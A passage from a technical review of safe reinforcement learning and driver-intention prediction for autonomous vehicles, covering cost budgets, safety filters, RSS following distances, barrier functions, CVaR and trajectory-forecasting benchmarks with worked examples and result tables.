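In a constrained Markov decision process, every step has a cost as well as a reward. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the task is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the budget. The most common way to solve this, according to *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), is to fold the constraint back into the score. The combined score, called the Lagrangian, adds the unspent part of the budget, weighted by a multiplier $\lambda$ that cannot be negative:

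$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(d - J_c(\pi)\big).$$

This resembles the weighted sum of progress and safety, and $\lambda$ is again the price of risk, but here the training process sets it. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) spells out the update, for a robot with a limit on its power use:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d),\ \lambda_{\min},\ \lambda_{\max}\big).$$

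Here $\hat J_c$ is the cost measured in recent trips, $\eta$ is a step size, and "clip" keeps the result within a fixed range. The designer chooses a collision budget instead of setting the weight $\lambda$ directly. Suppose the budget is one collision per 100 trips and the policy currently has five. With $\eta = 10$, $\lambda$ rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4, and collisions weigh more in the next round of training. Once the policy has fewer than one collision per 100 trips, $\lambda$ falls and the policy can drive faster.

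But the budget limits an average, so a policy that stays within it may still crash on one trip in 100, and the method includes no way to intervene on that trip. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026), which sets a budget for whole overtaking manoeuvres, describes its policy as strictly adhering to the limit. However, the limit applies to the expected cost of trajectories that a learned model predicts, so individual overtakes can still go badly.

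Crashes also become too rare to guide changes in $\lambda$ once a policy drives well, since most batches of trips contain none. Researchers therefore tend to set a limit on something more frequent. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, penalise being less than 1.2 seconds from another vehicle. At 25 m/s, the penalty begins at 30 metres. It is 0.1 per step at 27 metres and 0.9 at 3 metres, so nine steps just inside the 30-metre threshold count as much toward the limit as one step almost touching the car ahead.

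### Checking each action

A safety filter works on each action before the car carries it out. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) divides it into a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy, and a rule for when and how the fallback takes over. If the policy chooses from a short list of actions, the filter can mask the unsafe ones and leave the policy to pick the best of the rest. If the policy outputs continuous steering and acceleration, the filter usually looks for the smallest correction that makes the command safe:

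$$\min_u \ \tfrac12\,\lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to the safety constraints on } u.$$

The smallest correction can be a poor choice when a policy rates two very different manoeuvres as good, such as passing on the left and staying behind, because a compromise between them may be worse than either. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) therefore proposes a filter that searches for a safe trajectory close to the policy's whole probability distribution.

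*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a safety filter need not limit how well a policy eventually performs, although engineers commonly expect filters to hurt learning. If every action passes through the filter during training and the car keeps the same filter on the road, then with unlimited training the policy can perform as well as one trained to account for the constraints. Before that point, a policy with no information about its filter may keep attempting actions that the filter overrides. The proof also compares only policies under the same constraints, so if those constraints are too strict, the best policy that obeys them is still slow.

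*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* also derives a bound on how much reward a filter can cost. Huang and colleagues give a related bound on how far the expected returns of any two policies can differ:

$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \le \frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; E\,\lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s) - \pi'(\cdot \mid s) \rVert_1 .$$

The last factor is the average difference between their action probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the total return cannot exceed 100, but the fraction equals 10,000. A replaced action counts as a difference of 2, so the bound is informative only if the filter replaces fewer than one action in 200. If the filter intervenes more often, the bound does not rule out losing the entire return.

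### How large a gap is safe?

A filter needs a rule for what counts as safe. The best-known one for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because another driver can always force a collision.

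For two cars in one lane, RSS asks what happens if the leader brakes as hard as it can. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance as

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\max})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}}.$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. During its response time $\rho$, the rear car may accelerate at up to $a_{\max}$. After that it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero.

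If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the leader stops in 56.25 metres. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, so it covers 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s before it starts to brake. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 120.1 metres to stop, and the safe distance is 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 80.1 metres, and the safe distance drops to about 39 metres.

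If every car is five metres long and keeps exactly these distances, a lane carries about 1,280 vehicles per hour in the first case and 2,450 in the second. The cars, speed and formula are the same in both cases, so the difference in capacity comes entirely from the assumed braking rate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave such values to discussion with regulators, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) lists traffic law, regional custom and vehicle specifications as sources for them.

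The rule also limits which gaps a car may enter. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that under RSS, a situation between two cars is dangerous only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. A car may therefore drive alongside a van in the next lane, but if it moves into that lane, it loses the sideways distance and needs enough lengthwise distance both ahead and behind. At 6 m/s² of braking, the ego vehicle needs 39 metres ahead. It needs 82 metres behind, because the human driver there may take 1.5 seconds to respond instead of 0.5. Including the car itself, the gap has to be 126 metres long. A "normal" IDM driver wants only 47 metres at this speed, so in dense traffic the ego vehicle could wait a long time and miss its exit.

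A car that is too close to another must make what RSS calls a proper response, which in a single lane means braking within the response time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that this rule prevents collisions between cars in a lane. The response can be harsh, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* notes that it may be undesirable for comfort and fuel use. A car whose 39-metre following distance assumes it will brake at 6 m/s² may have to brake that hard.

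### Reachable sets and barrier functions

Reachability analysis computes every position another vehicle could occupy over the next few seconds, and the ego vehicle plans a path outside that region. The region grows quickly. A car at 30 m/s that can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 8 m/s² could be anywhere along a 20-metre stretch of its lane after two seconds, and along an 80-metre stretch after four. In dense traffic, these stretches soon cover the whole road.

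Researchers keep the regions small by excluding some behaviour. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes methods that leave out any movement for which the other driver alone would be to blame. The resulting guarantee, for these methods and for RSS, is that the car will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds.

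A control barrier function $h(x)$ is a measure of spare safety margin, positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller may only choose actions for which

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1,$$

so the margin may shrink by at most a fraction $\kappa$ per step and never falls below zero. In *LA-RL* (2025), Shu, Xu and colleagues use the gap to the car ahead minus a fixed distance and a distance that grows with speed. They set $\kappa$ to 0.8, with steps of 0.2 seconds. If the car is closing in at a steady 10 m/s, its margin shrinks by 2 metres per step, and the condition first forces it to act when 2.5 metres are left. With $\kappa = 0.1$ that would happen at 20 metres. Their planner also looks ten steps ahead, so it can brake earlier, but $\kappa$ still works as a setting for caution, much like the braking rate in RSS.

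### Planning for bad outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average return, so many good trips can make up for one terrible one. A risk-sensitive policy gives the bad outcomes more weight. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \frac1\beta \int_0^\beta F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $F_Z^{-1}(\tau)$ is the return that a fraction $\tau$ of trips fall below. Suppose that taking the gap ahead of the van scores 10 points in 95% of cases and −50 in the other 5%, while waiting always scores 6. Taking the gap has the higher average, 7 against 6. But at $\beta = 0.25$ its CVaR is (0.05 × −50 + 0.20 × 10)/0.25 = −2, and the car waits.

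*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines CVaR with an ensemble of five networks trained on different samples of the same experience. The networks' outputs tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations, so the size of the differences serves as a measure of uncertainty. The framework tightens a barrier-function filter as uncertainty rises, whereas simpler designs switch to a backup policy when the differences pass a threshold.

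The tests used a simulated intersection without traffic lights, among IDM drivers that look two seconds ahead and yield according to priority. The table shows runs to random destinations. "Froze" means the car ran out of time, and violations include collisions and broken traffic rules.

| Method | Arrived (%) | Froze (%) | Violation (%) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 75.4 | 3.5 | 21.1 | 8.5 |
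| Cost budget (Lagrangian) | 74.5 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| One-step correction from a linear estimate of cost | 77.3 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 8.9 |
| Repeated small corrections | 88.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
| Recovery policy above a risk threshold | 43.0 | 42.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |
| Fixed barrier filter | 9.2 | 86.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| CVaR and ensemble, no filter | 89.4 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 7.8 |
| CVaR and ensemble, adjustable filter | 92.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 7.3 |

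The fixed filter was no safer here than the adjustable one, and it left the car standing still in most runs. In a harder test, a left turn across dense traffic, the fixed filter had fewer violations (3.4% against 7.9%), but the car froze in 88% of runs. Li and colleagues explain that a car that barely moves also gathers little experience to learn from. The proof about unlimited training does not address this problem. Their tuning may have made the freezing worse, because they chose the filter's settings for the fewest violations, which favors settings that stop the car.

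Compared with repeated small corrections, the full system cut violations from 11.5% to 4.5% but drove 16% slower. Part of its advantage over the fixed filter comes from loosening the constraint in all but the most uncertain 5% of situations, where the filter is at full strength. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), which studies a similar idea, points out that this works only if low confidence signals risk. Five networks that learned from the same simulated drivers can agree with each other and all be wrong about a real driver.

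When Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, which makes CVaR equal to the ordinary average, violations increased. When they made $\beta$ very small, the car treated normal traffic as dangerous and froze.

### Collision-free on the highway

Two recent highway studies report policies that are both safer and more efficient than their competitors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, June 2026) combines a mask, which limits the car's actions, with a reward for driving fast only when it is safe. The car can speed up, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. At each step, a program checks whether the distances to the cars ahead and behind, in both lanes, would be enough if the leading car braked at its maximum. The mask permits actions based on the results. For example, if only the car ahead is too close, the mask permits only slowing down or changing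 lanes. The reward is the car's speed as a share of its desired speed while the distances are safe, and zero otherwise.

Most masks replace a blocked action with the policy's next choice. Yan and colleagues instead train 11 networks, each for a different set of permitted actions. When the mask blocks the main network's choice, a network trained on the remaining three actions chooses. If that choice is also blocked, a network trained on the remaining two chooses.

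The method was trained at a medium traffic density, with 24 other vehicles spaced 10 to 20 metres apart, and tested at six densities, from 8 vehicles spaced 20 to 30 metres apart to 44 vehicles spaced 5 to 10 metres apart. The simulated drivers were a random mix of aggressive, normal and cautious. The method stayed nearly collision-free at a competitive speed at all six densities, while ordinary reinforcement learning drove fast and crashed more as traffic thickened. Ten people who drove in the same simulator also had an uneven safety record across the densities.

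In further tests, neighbouring cars could force their way into the ego vehicle's lane as it approached. Each could do so once, with a probability of 1 in 9 for aggressive drivers, 1 in 27 for cautious ones and zero for normal ones, or about 5% on average. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision. The figure after each slash is for the tests with forced lane changes.

| Method | Two lanes | Merging | Exiting |
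|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 8.6 / 5.0 | 97.3 / 62.0 | 62.1 / 27.5 |
| Cost budget (Lagrangian) | 96.9 / 37.9 | 57.1 / 48.7 | 40.0 / 64.2 |
| IDM takes over from unsafe actions | 89.1 / 78.1 | 48.2 / 85.3 | 97.8 / 75.1 |
| Simple mask | 100 / 38.0 | 100 / 89.7 | 99.7 / 66.6 |
| Mask adapted to more lanes and ramps | 100 / 87.5 | 100 / 88.5 | 99.4 / 85.8 |
| Yan and colleagues | 100 / 92.9 | 100 / 95.4 | 100 / 92.7 |

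The mask makes the car miss exits. With the simple mask, the car avoided collisions in 99.7% of exit runs but reached the exit in only 42.3%. With the method of Yan and colleagues, it reached the exit in 80.2% of runs. With the IDM as a backup driver, it almost never reached the exit.

On a three-lane road, Yan and colleagues report an average speed of 7.34 m/s with no collisions. Forced lane changes lowered the speed by 9%, to 6.69 m/s, and raised the collision rate to 13.4%. These are city speeds, since the ego vehicle could do at most 10 m/s (36 km/h) and the traffic around it started at 5 to 6 m/s. For a car that brakes at 4 m/s², the RSS distance is 14 metres at 10 m/s and 79 metres at 30 m/s, so a strict distance rule restricts the car far less in this simulator than it would on a real highway.

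LA-RL, from December 2025, works at higher speeds, up to 30 m/s. A small language model takes a description of the traffic and outputs a decision to change lanes or keep going. A planner then computes the steering and acceleration under the barrier-function condition. Shu and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three traffic densities and ran 100 one-minute tests per density on a three-lane highway. A test counts as a success if it ends without a collision and the planner always finds a solution.

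| Method | Low density | Medium density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-RL | 100%, 22.4 m/s | 98%, 19.2 m/s | 84%, 17.8 m/s |
| PPO with attention | 94%, 20.0 m/s | 22%, 9.6 m/s | 2%, 9.1 m/s |
| Deep Q-network | 67%, 22.2 m/s | 24%, 20.1 m/s | 7%, 19.5 m/s |
| Rule-based system with a planner | 29%, 24.1 m/s | 10%, 23.6 m/s | 2%, 24.3 m/s |

At low density, LA-RL's closest competitor was a policy trained with PPO, which rarely changed lanes and just followed the car ahead. LA-RL changed lanes about four times a minute and travelled 172 metres farther. This is evidence that LA-RL can drive safely without losing progress of its own, but only in light traffic. At high density, LA-RL drove 21% slower than at low density and still failed in 16 of 100 runs. The other methods failed so often at high density that their average speeds mean little, as Shu and colleagues acknowledge.

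The planner succeeds partly because of slack, a term that lets it violate the barrier condition, with a penalty, when it cannot otherwise find a solution. Shu and colleagues attribute many of the rule-based system's failures to its lack of slack. In a second set of tests, they reduced the penalty for using slack. On a four-lane road, the average speed rose from 20.6 to 21.7 m/s and the success rate fell from 97.5% to 90%. The success rates in that set are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 runs, so the drop is probably only three runs. Still, a change in this direction is expected, because slack turns the barrier condition into another penalty whose weight someone has to choose.

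### Do the results hold with other drivers?

Huang and colleagues tested this directly. They trained lane-change policies among simulated drivers that follow the IDM and MOBIL, then ran them on recorded traffic from US Highway 101. Their own method starts with a teacher, a cautious policy trained in a simpler environment. During training, the teacher takes over for the rest of an episode whenever the safety cost gets too high. The figures below for simulated drivers are for medium density.

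| Method | Crash ratio, simulated drivers | Crash ratio, recorded traffic | Speed, simulated drivers (m/s) | Speed, recorded traffic (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.09 | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| PPO with a cost budget | 0.05 | 0.15 | 20.3 | 19.5 |
| Soft actor-critic with a cost budget | 0.08 | 0.39 | 20.8 | 20.8 |

Among simulated drivers, the new method was both faster and safer than the two policies with a cost budget. It kept that lead in recorded traffic, but its crash rate was nine times as high as among simulated drivers, at practically the same speed. Some of those crashes may be artefacts, since recorded cars do not react and a real driver would often have braked for the ego vehicle. But the simulated IDM drivers brake as hard as necessary, which makes crashes too rare, so neither test shows how often the policy would crash among people.

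Small samples also make the safety results less certain. A policy that crashes on 1% of trips has a 37% chance of completing 100 trips without a crash, so a "100% collision-free" result in a test of that size doesn't rule out a crash rate that would be unacceptable on the road.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that more simulation would not settle the matter. Even if engineers have shown that a simulator correctly predicts one policy's crash rate, it may be wrong for a new policy. The new policy may do something odd that confuses human drivers, and if the simulated drivers are not confused, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes. Mobileye had an interest in this argument, which favours a formal standard such as its own over test mileage. The argument still has some force here, because a policy trained in a simulator learns to exploit whatever its simulated drivers allow.

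### What a guarantee assumes

Several of these methods come with the word "guarantee". Lu, Lin and Tian (2025), in *Safe Autonomous Lane Changing*, for instance, describe a planner with guaranteed collision avoidance. Their theorem says that the car is safe if, at every moment, a straight line separates the space it may use from the region each other vehicle occupies. This is true, but it takes the regions as given. If the van speeds up unexpectedly, the line is in the wrong place. Every method needs some assumption of this kind:

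| Method | What other drivers must do | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Cost budget | Behave on average as they did in training | The average cost can exceed the budget |
| RSS | Brake no harder than assumed when ahead; respond and brake as assumed when behind | A collision is possible, but the ego vehicle is not to blame |
| Reachable sets | Stay within the assumed physical limits and traffic rules | They can enter the space the car planned to use |
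| Barrier filter of Li and colleagues | Hold their speed and direction | The real margin is smaller than the calculated one |
| CVaR | Produce no worse outcomes than in training | The policy underestimates the risk |

The assumptions of RSS are unusually explicit but still demanding. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) observes that collisions disappear only if everyone follows the rules, which is unrealistic. In the tests with forced lane changes, other cars entered the safe distance through no fault of the ego vehicle, and a method with no collisions in normal traffic crashed in 5% to 13% of runs. Under RSS, the other driver would probably be at fault in most of those crashes, which matters more for legal liability than for passenger safety. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* makes the same point about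 filters in general, which keep acting outside the conditions their designers assumed but no longer guarantee anything.

Sometimes no safe action is left. With Yan and colleagues' mask, this happens when the cars ahead and behind are both too close and the other lane is blocked. The mask then permits only holding speed, which the procedure counts as safe by construction. But if the ego vehicle is doing 10 m/s and the car 5 metres ahead is doing 5 m/s, holding speed leads to a collision in one second. Under RSS, the car would brake, since the driver behind is responsible for keeping enough distance. LA-RL uses slack and accepts a smaller margin. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes no command within the car's physical limits may satisfy their filter's constraint, and they leave the problem to future work.

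*Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* points out that RSS does not need to estimate what other drivers intend, because it prepares for the worst they could do within the assumed limits. In the lane-change example, it therefore requires a 126-metre gap whether the driver behind is about to accelerate or is already slowing to let the car in. A car that could tell these two drivers apart could use much shorter gaps, but its safety would then depend on judging their intentions correctly.

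## How does a car infer what a nearby driver intends?

To move safely into a gap shorter than the 126 metres that RSS requires, the ego vehicle has to estimate the intention, type and future path of the driver behind. A driver's type, such as timid or aggressive, lasts for the whole encounter, but an intention, such as yielding, may last only a few seconds. The planner ultimately needs the future path, which is the sequence of positions the driver's car will occupy. Intention and type both help to predict that path, since timid and aggressive drivers who intend to yield will brake at different rates.

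| Evidence | Most useful for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Speed changes | Intention to yield or close a gap; desired speed | The driver may be reacting to someone else |
| Drift within the lane | Intention to change lanes | People also wander and cut curves |
| Gaps accepted or refused | Driver type | Most drivers face few such choices while the ego vehicle is nearby |
| Indicators | Intention to turn or change lanes | Drivers forget to use them or to switch them off |
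| Road layout | Future path | A lane that ends makes a merge certain but leaves its timing open |

### Updating a belief

Suppose the ego vehicle wants to move into the gap ahead of a trailing car, whose driver will either yield or hold speed. At first the two are equally likely. Each slight deceleration is three times as likely from a driver who is yielding as from one who is holding speed. With two possibilities, Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

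$$\frac{P(\text{yield}\mid o)}{P(\text{hold}\mid o)} = \frac{P(o\mid \text{yield})}{P(o\mid \text{hold})}\times\frac{P(\text{yield})}{P(\text{hold})}.$$

Each deceleration triples the odds that the driver is yielding, from 1:1 to 3:1, 9:1 and then 27:1. The probability of yielding therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.75, 0.90 and then 0.96.

This calculation treats each deceleration as independent evidence. But lifting a foot off the accelerator just once produces a series of slightly lower speed readings. If all three decelerations came from one such movement, they justify a belief of 0.75, not 0.96.

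The calculation also assumes that the driver never changes their mind. If there is a 10% chance that they do so between readings, the belief rises from 0.50 to 0.75, 0.88 and then 0.92, and further decelerations cannot raise it above about 0.95.

### Choosing among a few manoeuvres

*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) applies this kind of filter to highway driving. The filter tracks the probabilities that a driver intends to keep the lane, move left or move right. It updates them 25 times a second with a POMDP belief update that leaves out the ego vehicle's actions. This update allows for the driver changing their mind.

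The filter learns from highD, a set of drone recordings covering about 45,000 km of driving. It learns how often drivers switch from one intention to another, and what speeds, accelerations and gaps to neighbouring cars typically precede each manoeuvre. The method assumes that the three manoeuvres cover every case and that each observation depends only on the current intention, which Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge is only approximately true.

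Here, a driver's "intention" means what the car does within a set number of seconds, called the horizon. "Left" means that the car moved left in that time, so a driver who planned to change lanes but decided against it counts as keeping the lane.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test data in which half the examples were lane changes. The boosted trees and the Gaussian mixture are two ways of modelling the observations within the filter. The transformer is a neural network from an earlier study, probably tested on a different sample of highD.

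| Horizon (s) | Boosted trees | Gaussian mixture | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 95.1 | – |
| 2 | 99.2 | 98.0 | – |
| 3 | 98.6 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 92.5 |
| 5 | 91.8 | 80.0 | 87.8 |
| 6 | 89.2 | 80.6 | 83.9 |

A model with a six-second horizon may give much less than six seconds of warning, because a lane change one second away also falls within the horizon. Kılınç and colleagues separately tested whether models could identify the correct side at least a set time before the car crossed the line. When that minimum time was long, even models trained with a six-second horizon predicted very few lane changes.

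At a four-second horizon, the best version caught 94.4% of moves to the left and 90.8% of moves to the right, and it wrongly flagged 1.7% of the cars that kept their lane. A larger share of its alarms would be false on the road, because lane changes are much rarer there than in the test data. If a car changed lanes within the next four seconds in 20 of every 1,000 cases, the filter would catch about 19 of these and raise about 17 false alarms among the other 980, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. A model that always predicted "keep" would be right 98% of the time, which is why *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy alone for early predictions.

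The most useful evidence depends on how far ahead the car is predicting. Kılınç and colleagues also tested a simple rule that uses only sideways speed. It was the least accurate method at horizons of three seconds or more, and it fell further behind as the horizon grew. Information about neighbouring cars helped the boosted trees most at long horizons. Shortly before a lane change, the car is already drifting, but several seconds earlier the only sign may be a reason to change lanes, such as a slow truck ahead and an empty lane beside it. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025) reports that the difficulty of prediction and the most informative measurements also differ between ramps and straight stretches.

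### Estimating a driver's type

A preferred time gap can take any value, so a short list of options does not suit driver types. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, instead estimated the IDM and MOBIL parameters of each simulated driver with a particle filter. A particle is one complete guess at a driver's parameters, and the filter keeps up to 1,000 of them per car. Every 0.75 seconds it repeats four steps:

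1. It draws a new set of particles from the old one, favouring those with high weights.
2. It uses each particle's parameters to simulate the car one step ahead, with some random variation in speed.
3. It compares the simulated speed $\hat v$ with the observed speed $v$ and gives the particle a weight of $\exp(-(v-\hat v)^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is 0.5 m/s. If the simulated car made the wrong lane-change decision, the weight shrinks to a fifth.
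4. It adds noise to a tenth of the new particles, so that the set does not shrink to a few identical guesses.

A particle that predicts the speed exactly gets a weight of 1. An error of 0.5 m/s reduces the weight to 0.61, and an error of 1 m/s reduces it to 0.14. The filter estimates an individual driver's parameters during the encounter. It assumes that the driver follows the IDM and MOBIL with fixed parameters, and it returns the best-fitting set even if that assumption is wrong.

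Desired speed is easy to estimate, because drivers spend most of their time near it. Predicting how a driver will react to the ego vehicle is much harder. On an open road the gap $g$ is much larger than the desired gap $g^*$, so the term $(g^*/g)^2$ in the IDM almost vanishes, and the driver's preferred time gap has almost no effect on how the car moves. Even when the driver is following another car at a steady speed, we can infer only a combination of parameters. At 30 m/s, a standstill distance of 2 metres with a time gap of 1.5 seconds gives a desired gap of 47 metres, and so does 5 metres with 1.4 seconds.

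The filter's usefulness therefore depends on whether drivers who like to go fast also tend to be pushy. Sunberg and colleagues tested this on the four-lane freeway task. When the parameters were unrelated, a planner that knew every driver's parameters reached the target lane 9 seconds sooner than one that treated everyone as "normal", which halved the time with the same rate of hard braking. A planner that relied on the filter's single best guess gained little of this benefit. When one trait, aggressiveness, determined all the parameters, the planner using the best guess did as well as the one that knew them all. With a correlation of 0.75, it kept most of the benefit. Sunberg and colleagues conclude that engineers need to know how these traits are correlated in real drivers.

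### Inferring what a driver values

Reinforcement learning finds a policy for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning works in the other direction and looks for a reward that would explain the driving people actually do. Sunberg and colleagues mention it as a way to obtain the ego vehicle's own reward, but it can also describe other drivers. A common version assumes that a driver chooses a path $\xi$ with probability

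$$P(\xi) \propto \exp\big(w_1 f_1(\xi) + \dots + w_n f_n(\xi)\big),$$

where the features $f_i$ measure things such as time lost, braking and closeness to other cars. The method learns the weights $w_i$.

Suppose drivers yield in 75% of encounters of a certain kind and hold their speed in the rest. Yielding is then three times as likely as holding speed, so its total reward must be higher by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. This difference could mean that the drivers care little about lost time or that they care a lot about keeping their distance. Separating the two weights requires data from encounters in which yielding delays the driver by different amounts.

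The method assumes that the designer has chosen the right features and that people drive roughly in line with their preferences. A driver who fails to brake because of a phone call will appear not to mind being close to other cars.

### Predicting paths directly

Most current predictors forecast paths without labeling the intention behind them. A neural network receives the map and the last few seconds of every nearby road user's movement, and outputs several possible paths, each with a probability. *Mind the Noise* (Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, DeMo++, which outputs six paths covering the next six seconds. Like most recent predictors, DeMo++ is a transformer, a kind of network that learns how much weight to give each lane and each other vehicle when it forecasts a particular vehicle's path.

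If the predicted paths on which the trailing car stays behind the ego vehicle have a combined probability of 70%, the planner can treat 70% as the probability that the car will yield. The network learns from recordings how past movement predicts future movement, without any formula for how people drive. This approach relies on current traffic resembling those recordings and on a handful of paths covering what might happen.

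Training is awkward because each recording contains only one future. The network usually represents the possible futures as a Gaussian mixture,

$$p(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \mathcal N(y;\, \hat y_k, \Sigma_k),$$

where $\hat y_k$ is a predicted path, $p_k$ its probability and $\Sigma_k$ the spread around it. As Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, explain, fitting this formula directly tends to make all the paths nearly identical. Developers therefore use winner-take-all training, which adjusts only the path closest to the recorded one and raises its probability.

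Winner-take-all training keeps the paths diverse, but Wu and colleagues show that it makes the probabilities uninformative. It closely resembles K-means clustering, which tends to split one large group into many small ones. Suppose a driver has an 80% chance of going straight and a 20% chance of turning. If the network divides "straight" among 40 similar paths and "turn" among four, each straight path gets 2% and each turning path gets 5%. A planner that keeps only the four most probable paths would then prepare only for a turn. This can happen in practice because many models start with 64 paths and keep five or six. Wu and colleagues suggest merging similar paths and adding up their probabilities, which requires no retraining.

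Forecasts for separate vehicles may also be incompatible with each other, with two cars predicted to take the same gap. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, addressed this at Waymo by borrowing a method from language models. They divide movement into short steps and represent each step by a token from a fixed vocabulary, as a language model does with pieces of words. The network then predicts the tokens of all road users together:

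$$P(A_1,\dots,A_T\mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{m=1}^{M} P(a_t^m \mid A_{<t}, S).$$

Here $S$ is the scene and $a_t^m$ is the token of road user $m$ at step $t$. Each token depends on everyone's earlier tokens $A_{<t}$, so a predicted van can slow down for a car that began to move over in the previous step. Within a step, the model treats road users' movements as independent. The car can estimate the probability that the van yields by generating 100 futures and counting those in which the van yields.

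In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of this type on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. The models forecast eight road users at a time, 11 seconds ahead. Their training error fell as the computing power used for training grew, following a power law like those for language models.

### Results on interactive benchmarks

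Waymo's interaction benchmark tests joint forecasts for road users who affect each other's movements. A model submits six possible joint futures for each scene. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) describes Parallel ModeSeq, which won the 2025 challenge. This model generates its futures in order. Its training favours the earliest future that comes close to the recorded movements, so that likely futures come first and later ones cover the alternatives. The table shows it with four other entries.

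| Model | Average error (m) | Final error (m) | Misses (%) | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel ModeSeq | 0.77 | 1.69 | 37.8 | 0.295 |
| QCNet with braids | 0.92 | 2.09 | 48.0 | 0.149 |
| TrajFlow | 0.94 | 2.15 | 41.8 | 0.253 |
| IMPACT | 0.97 | 2.27 | 43.2 | 0.266 |
| Waymo's baseline | 1.91 | 5.03 | 77.5 | 0.065 |

Both errors are for whichever of the six predicted futures turned out to be most accurate. A miss means that none of the six ended close enough to what happened. Mean average precision is higher when a model gives high probabilities to futures that turn out to be correct.

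The winner's miss rate was 28% for vehicles, 36% for pedestrians and 49% for cyclists. On Waymo's benchmark for single road users, a closely related model's miss rate for vehicles was only 11%. The scenes differ, but most of the gap probably comes from having to predict several road users correctly at once. QCNet with braids had the second-lowest average error but much poorer precision, so it produced good futures but didn't rank them well. It also learns to predict how paths will cross, and *Future-Interactions-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Braid Theory* (2026) reports that this improves joint forecasts.

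The best models are also weak at ranking their predicted paths. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that another benchmark, Argoverse 2, adds a penalty of $(1-p_k)^2$ to the final error, where $p_k$ is the probability the model gave to its most accurate path. ModeSeq, the single-road-user version of the Waymo winner, has a final error of 1.26 metres on Argoverse 2, or 1.87 with the penalty, so the penalty averages 0.61. A model that gave all six paths the same probability would have an only slightly worse penalty of 0.69. Part of the penalty is harmless, because several similar paths may share the probability of one manoeuvre.

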